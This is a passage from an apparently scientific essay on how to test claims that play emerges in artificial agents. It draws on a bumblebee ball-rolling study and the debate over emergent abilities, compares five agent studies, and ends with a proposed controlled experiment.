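4. **Show that the agent did not copy it from training data.** This guards against mistaking recall for invention. It is easy for an agent that began as a random network and never saw human data. A language model may have copied a particular game, the tendency to start games, or both. Strange objects and unfamiliar physics test only whether it copied the game. To test the tendency, someone would have to train a model on text with the descriptions of play taken out.
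5. **Show that individuals differ, and that each one changes lawfully with its state.** This guards against mistaking noise or a rigid habit for a preference.
6. **Predict when the behaviour will appear and disappear.** Almost any record of behaviour will fit some story afterwards. A useful prediction names at least one condition in which the agent should stop playing.
7. **Find the internal mechanism.** Different causes can produce the same behaviour. If some quantity inside the network rises before each bout of play, researchers can hold it down artificially. The agent should then play less but still be able to build when someone asks it to.

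A claim that play emerged can be sound without some of this evidence. Biologists accept that kittens play, although nobody has a full account of the mechanism. But discovering a hidden reward for building would refute a claim of emergence.

### Measuring individuality and information

Biologists measure how consistently individuals differ with a number called repeatability:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

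Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between individuals and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance within one individual over time. Suppose we record the share of each hour that agents spend on pictures. If the variance is 0.04 between agents and 0.01 within an agent from hour to hour, $R$ is 0.8. If agents pick a pastime at random every hour, $R$ is close to 0.

On the island, only the agents' files carried over from one hour to the next, so an experimenter could give agent 12's files to ten new copies. If all ten went on making pictures, the files would be enough to explain agent 12's individuality.

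It is harder to show that an activity yields no useful information. One island agent reached a ledge that had seemed too high, then removed a supporting block and tried again to find out how high it could climb. The agent learned something from this, though it may have looked playful.

The imitation test that Viteri and colleagues used for exploration also applies here, since a record contains nothing new if someone could fake it from what the agent already has. They measure the error of the best possible fake:

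$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_{G}\,\sup_{Q}\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big)$$

$E$ is the record the agent has, $T$ is the record someone wants to fake, and $G$ is a method of producing the fake. $Q$ is a possible world, and $G$ must work in every such world without information about which one is real. The distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the real and fake records.

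In the alarm machine, an agent that inspects with probability $s$ can fake the inspection result with an error of $(1-s)/2$. The error falls from 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin, when the agent never inspects to 0 when it always does.

Varied activity isn't necessarily informative. In another of their small test worlds, every agent that maximised occupancy had only a one-in-three chance of looking up the one unknown fact.

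Nobody can calculate $\delta$ for a room of blocks, but experimenters can test whether building improves the agent's predictions. Before a bout of building, they copy the agent, including its memory, and have the copy predict what the blocks will do in a set of test cases. They repeat the test after the bout. If the predictions are no better, the agent learned nothing about blocks that it could use.

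### How researchers tested bumblebees

Biologists needed similar evidence when they claimed that an insect plays. In an experiment where bumblebees learned to roll balls for a reward, researchers noticed that the bees often rolled them for no apparent benefit. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) later tested whether this was play. For their first two experiments, they tagged each bee within a day of its emerging as an adult. In the first, no bee could leave the nest unless the experiment was running, so the researchers knew each bee's whole history with balls, whereas nobody has a comparable history for a large language model.

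In the first experiment, 45 bees could walk along a clear path to unlimited sugar solution and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path, and nine balls were stuck to the floor on the other. Over 18 days, with three hours of access a day, the bees rolled balls 910 times. One bee did it 117 times. Before its first roll, a bee was about equally likely to enter either side. Afterwards, the bees entered the side with loose balls 1,467 times and the other side 952 times.

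The bees rolled most when they were three to seven days old, but this could have been because the balls were new to them. The second experiment separated age from novelty by introducing balls to 13 young and 33 older workers at the same time. Eleven of the young bees and 14 of the older ones rolled balls, and the young bees averaged 11 rolls, compared with 4 for the older bees.

The third experiment tested whether rolling is itself rewarding. For two days, 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that alternated between blue and yellow every twenty minutes. Half the bees found balls in the chamber when it was blue, and the other half when it was yellow. Each bee then chose between a blue chamber and a yellow one, both without balls. Bees generally preferred yellow, but they were more likely to choose whichever colour had been paired with balls.

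| Burghardt's criterion | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully functional | looked for signs of feeding, clearing clutter and mating | no bee bit a ball or put out its tongue to one; balls went in all directions; males rolled balls 330 times but attempted to mate only 16 times, always with real females |
| Rewarding in itself | the choice between coloured chambers | a preference for the colour that had gone with balls |
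| Different from the serious version | compared rolling with handling flowers, mating and defence | different movements, and no gain in speed with practice |
| Repeated but not rigid | timed and traced the rolls | from 0.4 to 31 seconds, and from 2 to 601 millimetres |
| Begun in a relaxed state | provided unlimited food and avoided handling the bees | no signs of stress, but no comparison with stressed bees |

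Quaglia (2022) reports in *Do bees play?* that Burghardt, who was not involved, ranked this among the best experiments on animal play. But the chamber without balls was empty, so the bees may have liked having objects around more than they liked rolling them. A chamber with balls stuck to the floor would have tested this. The estimate of the colour effect is also imprecise. It implies that bees trained with balls in a yellow chamber had about 5.5 times the odds of choosing yellow, with a 95 per cent range of 1.2 to 24.

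Galpayage Dona and colleagues kept every bee well fed, so they could not show that hunger stops bees from rolling balls. They also acknowledge that captive bees may roll balls because they lack the stimulation they would get outdoors. Boredom would not rule out play, since it is compatible with Burghardt's fifth criterion. The researchers did not test whether rolling balls improves later skills such as handling flowers.

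The main lesson for research on artificial agents is how the bee researchers tested rival explanations. They worked out what the bees should do if each explanation were true, then checked whether the bees did it. If the bees had been rolling balls to search for food, the rolling should have dropped off soon after they first explored the balls. Instead, it increased for a few days before declining.

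### When the measure creates the jump

Researchers sometimes call an ability emergent because it appears suddenly as models get larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the choice of measure. If an agent places each block successfully with probability $p$, and a tower needs ten successes in a row, the chance of finishing it is $p^{10}$.

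| Chance of placing one block | Average blocks placed before a failure, up to ten | Chance of a ten-block tower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 90% |

Someone who counted only finished towers would see almost no progress and then a sudden new ability, even though the agent's skill with single blocks had improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic. Models' scores seemed to jump when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when each correct digit counted. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps came from two all-or-nothing measures.

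Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergent abilities in language models, replied that an all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, since an answer to a sum isn't useful just because most of its digits are right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the prediction error fell below a threshold, even with a smooth measure, so some jumps in ability may be real.

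This debate is about suddenness, which isn't part of the definition of emergence used here. Play could appear gradually without being written into the ground rules, or it could appear suddenly because a designer had added a reward for it.

Thresholds can distort a comparison of how much agents play. In the study that compared Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the judge reported only episodes that scored at least 50 on one of the four signatures. An agent with ten episodes that scored 45 on every signature would total zero, while one with ten that scored 55 would total 550 on each signature. The island timelines also leave out activities shorter than five minutes, which could hide brief games. Publishing all the scores and durations alongside any cut-off would make comparisons fairer.

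### A simpler description at a higher level

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a stricter test than an impressive or unexpected ability. They argue that when something emerges, a few higher-level variables should be able to replace a great deal of lower-level detail. Temperature and pressure do this for a gas, because we can use them to predict much of its behavior without tracking its molecules.

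For play, the equivalent would be a short theory that predicts what an agent does next without the full contents of its network. A rough test is how much the theory shortens a description of the behaviour. Thirteen island agents have 390 hours of activity in total. Suppose each hour contains one of five equally common pastimes. Listing the pastimes takes $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits an hour, or about 906 bits in total. If agents repeat the last hour's pastime 80 per cent of the time and otherwise switch to any of the others with equal probability, using that rule reduces the list to 1.12 bits an hour, or about 438 in total. The rule shortens the description overall if stating it takes fewer than the 468 bits it saves.

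This test requires much more than showing that the designers didn't ask for play. It would also rule out some uninteresting cases, since a collection of unrelated accidents has no short description. But it can't replace the list of ground rules, because a robot rewarded for stacking has a very short description even though its stacking did not emerge. The test is most useful when the variables in the theory also correspond to something inside the agent.

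### How five cases measure up

The table applies the seven steps, with the fifth split in two, to the best-known behaviour in each case. "Failed" means the evidence goes against the claim, and "untested" means no reported experiment settles it.

| | Learning-progress robots: biting and bashing toys | Meta-learning explorers: trying unknown options | Homeostatic agents: choosing food by need | Hide-and-seek: shelters and box-riding | Island agents: games and pictures |
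|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the ground rules | failed | met | met | met | failed |
| Suspect components removed | untested | met | met | met | met for the persona only |
| Persists without reward or information | failed | failed | untested | untested | untested |
| Not copied from training data | met | untested | met | met | failed |
| Individuals differ | met | untested | untested | untested | met |
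| Changes lawfully with state | met | met | met | untested | untested |
| Predicted in advance | untested | failed | untested | failed | untested |
| Mechanism found | met | untested | untested | untested | untested |

Some of these marks are debatable. The learning-progress robots meet the mechanism requirement only because their designers wrote the mechanism, which is also why they fail the first step. The homeostatic agents pass the first step because no rule mentioned food colour, but rewarding them for correcting a shortage comes close to specifying which food they choose.

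The meta-learning explorers have the best evidence from removing components, because Rentschler and Roberts gradually reduced repetition and memory. They fail the prediction criterion, because the researchers wrongly expected the agents to need credit for rewards in later episodes in order to explore the three options. It is unclear whether training data contributed to their exploration, because the network had already learned from human text. The researchers also filled its memory with records of random actions before each test.

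Hide-and-seek fails on prediction because its designers did not expect box-riding.

The island agents fail the first step because of the persona text and Anthropic's published aims for Claude. They also fail on copying because they play familiar human games, though this does not settle where their tendency to start games came from.

The island study also left two of Burghardt's criteria untested, the relaxed state and the difference from serious behaviour.

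Across the five cases, the agents that behaved most playfully had the most complicated ground rules. The agents with simpler rules mostly worked for a reward, and nobody watched them for long enough after the reward was gone to tell whether they would play without it.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would give agents with different objectives identical bodies and worlds, then make the blocks useless. The island's simulator would suit this experiment because it is open source, defines each world with a short script, and can save an agent and its world and resume both later.

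**Agents.** There are seven groups of 24, all with the same body, battery and commands, including a command to sleep.

- One group gets a reward only for food.
- Another gets the food reward plus a reward for learning progress.
- A third maximises its occupancy of future actions and states, and stops for good if its battery runs out.
- A fourth gets a reward for relief from hunger and fatigue.
- A fifth inherits a reward that evolved in earlier generations. This reward depends only on raw sensor readings, and agents reproduced whenever they had enough energy.
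- A sixth runs on a language model without a persona.
- A control group picks at random among safe skills that it has already learned.

The language-model agents see objects labeled with numbers instead of names such as Spire. Every minute they receive an observation, but no instruction to continue.

In the work phase, half the food lies on the ground and half on ledges that an agent can reach only by stacking blocks. Agents that learn by trial and error first practise in fast simulation. All agents except those in the control group move on after reaching a ledge in nine out of ten attempts.

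The agents then go through a surplus phase of 20 one-hour sessions, in which the battery stays full, there is no food, and the blocks no longer have a use. The agents keep learning during this phase, so they can unlearn old habits.

The experimenters then save every agent and run it twice from that point, for five sessions each. The battery stays full in one run, while in the other it runs down and there is food on the ground. Stacking is useless in both, so any difference in stacking between them must come from the agent's state. Extra runs could test how the agents respond to losing the blocks for a while or having to give something up to reach them.

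Software records how long each agent handles blocks, how similar its arrangements are to earlier ones, and how its movements differ from those it used to reach food. Copies of the agent take the prediction test before and after each bout. People judge a sample of the bouts by watching only the moving blocks, without seeing the agent's words or knowing its group.

Before the start, the researchers publish a rule for what counts as play. For example, over the last ten surplus sessions an agent must

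- handle blocks for at least a tenth of the time, with no downward trend;
- return to earlier activities in new forms more often than the control group does;
- move differently from the way it moved when it stacked blocks for food;
- get no better at predicting the blocks.

The agent must then cut its time with the blocks by at least half when its battery runs low. The researchers also publish the raw figures, so that readers can check whether a difference is due only to the choice of cut-offs.

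| View | Expected in the surplus phase | Expected when the battery runs down |
|---|---|---|
| Designed curiosity | handles blocks until its predictions stop improving, then moves on | goes for food |
| Ordinary reward | keeps stacking in the old way, less and less often | goes for food |
| One general principle | stays active and varied, but returns to old activities no more than the control group | moves directly to food, with less variety |
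| Bodily needs alone | mostly rests | eats, then rests again |
| Needs with an evolved reward | plays, if play helped its ancestors | stops playing until it has eaten |
| A language model without a task | makes many recognisably human things | plays as before, unless its text tells it that hungry characters stop |

For the language-model group, further runs remove the memory template, the hourly reset, or both, and others use another company's model in the same software. The original island project cost about $8,000, and its published design implies about 1,300 agent-hours, or around $6 per agent-hour. At similar prices, each version of this group would cost roughly $6,000 for 24 agents running about 40 hours each. Evolving a reward in simulation could well be the most expensive part.

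The most striking result would be play in the group with only a food reward, or in the group with only hunger and fatigue. Those agents would have no training on human text, no drive towards novelty and no inherited taste for blocks, so a sceptic could attribute the play to very few other sources. Researchers could then search the agents' networks for activity that rises before a bout of play.

If the agents with evolved rewards played and those two groups didn't, selection would be enough to produce play, but each agent would have inherited its preference for playing. If only the language-model agents played, the most likely source would be human text or the company's training. It would be weaker evidence if every other group failed to play, because the agents might be too simple or the blocks too dull. The experimenters should then try again with more interesting objects.
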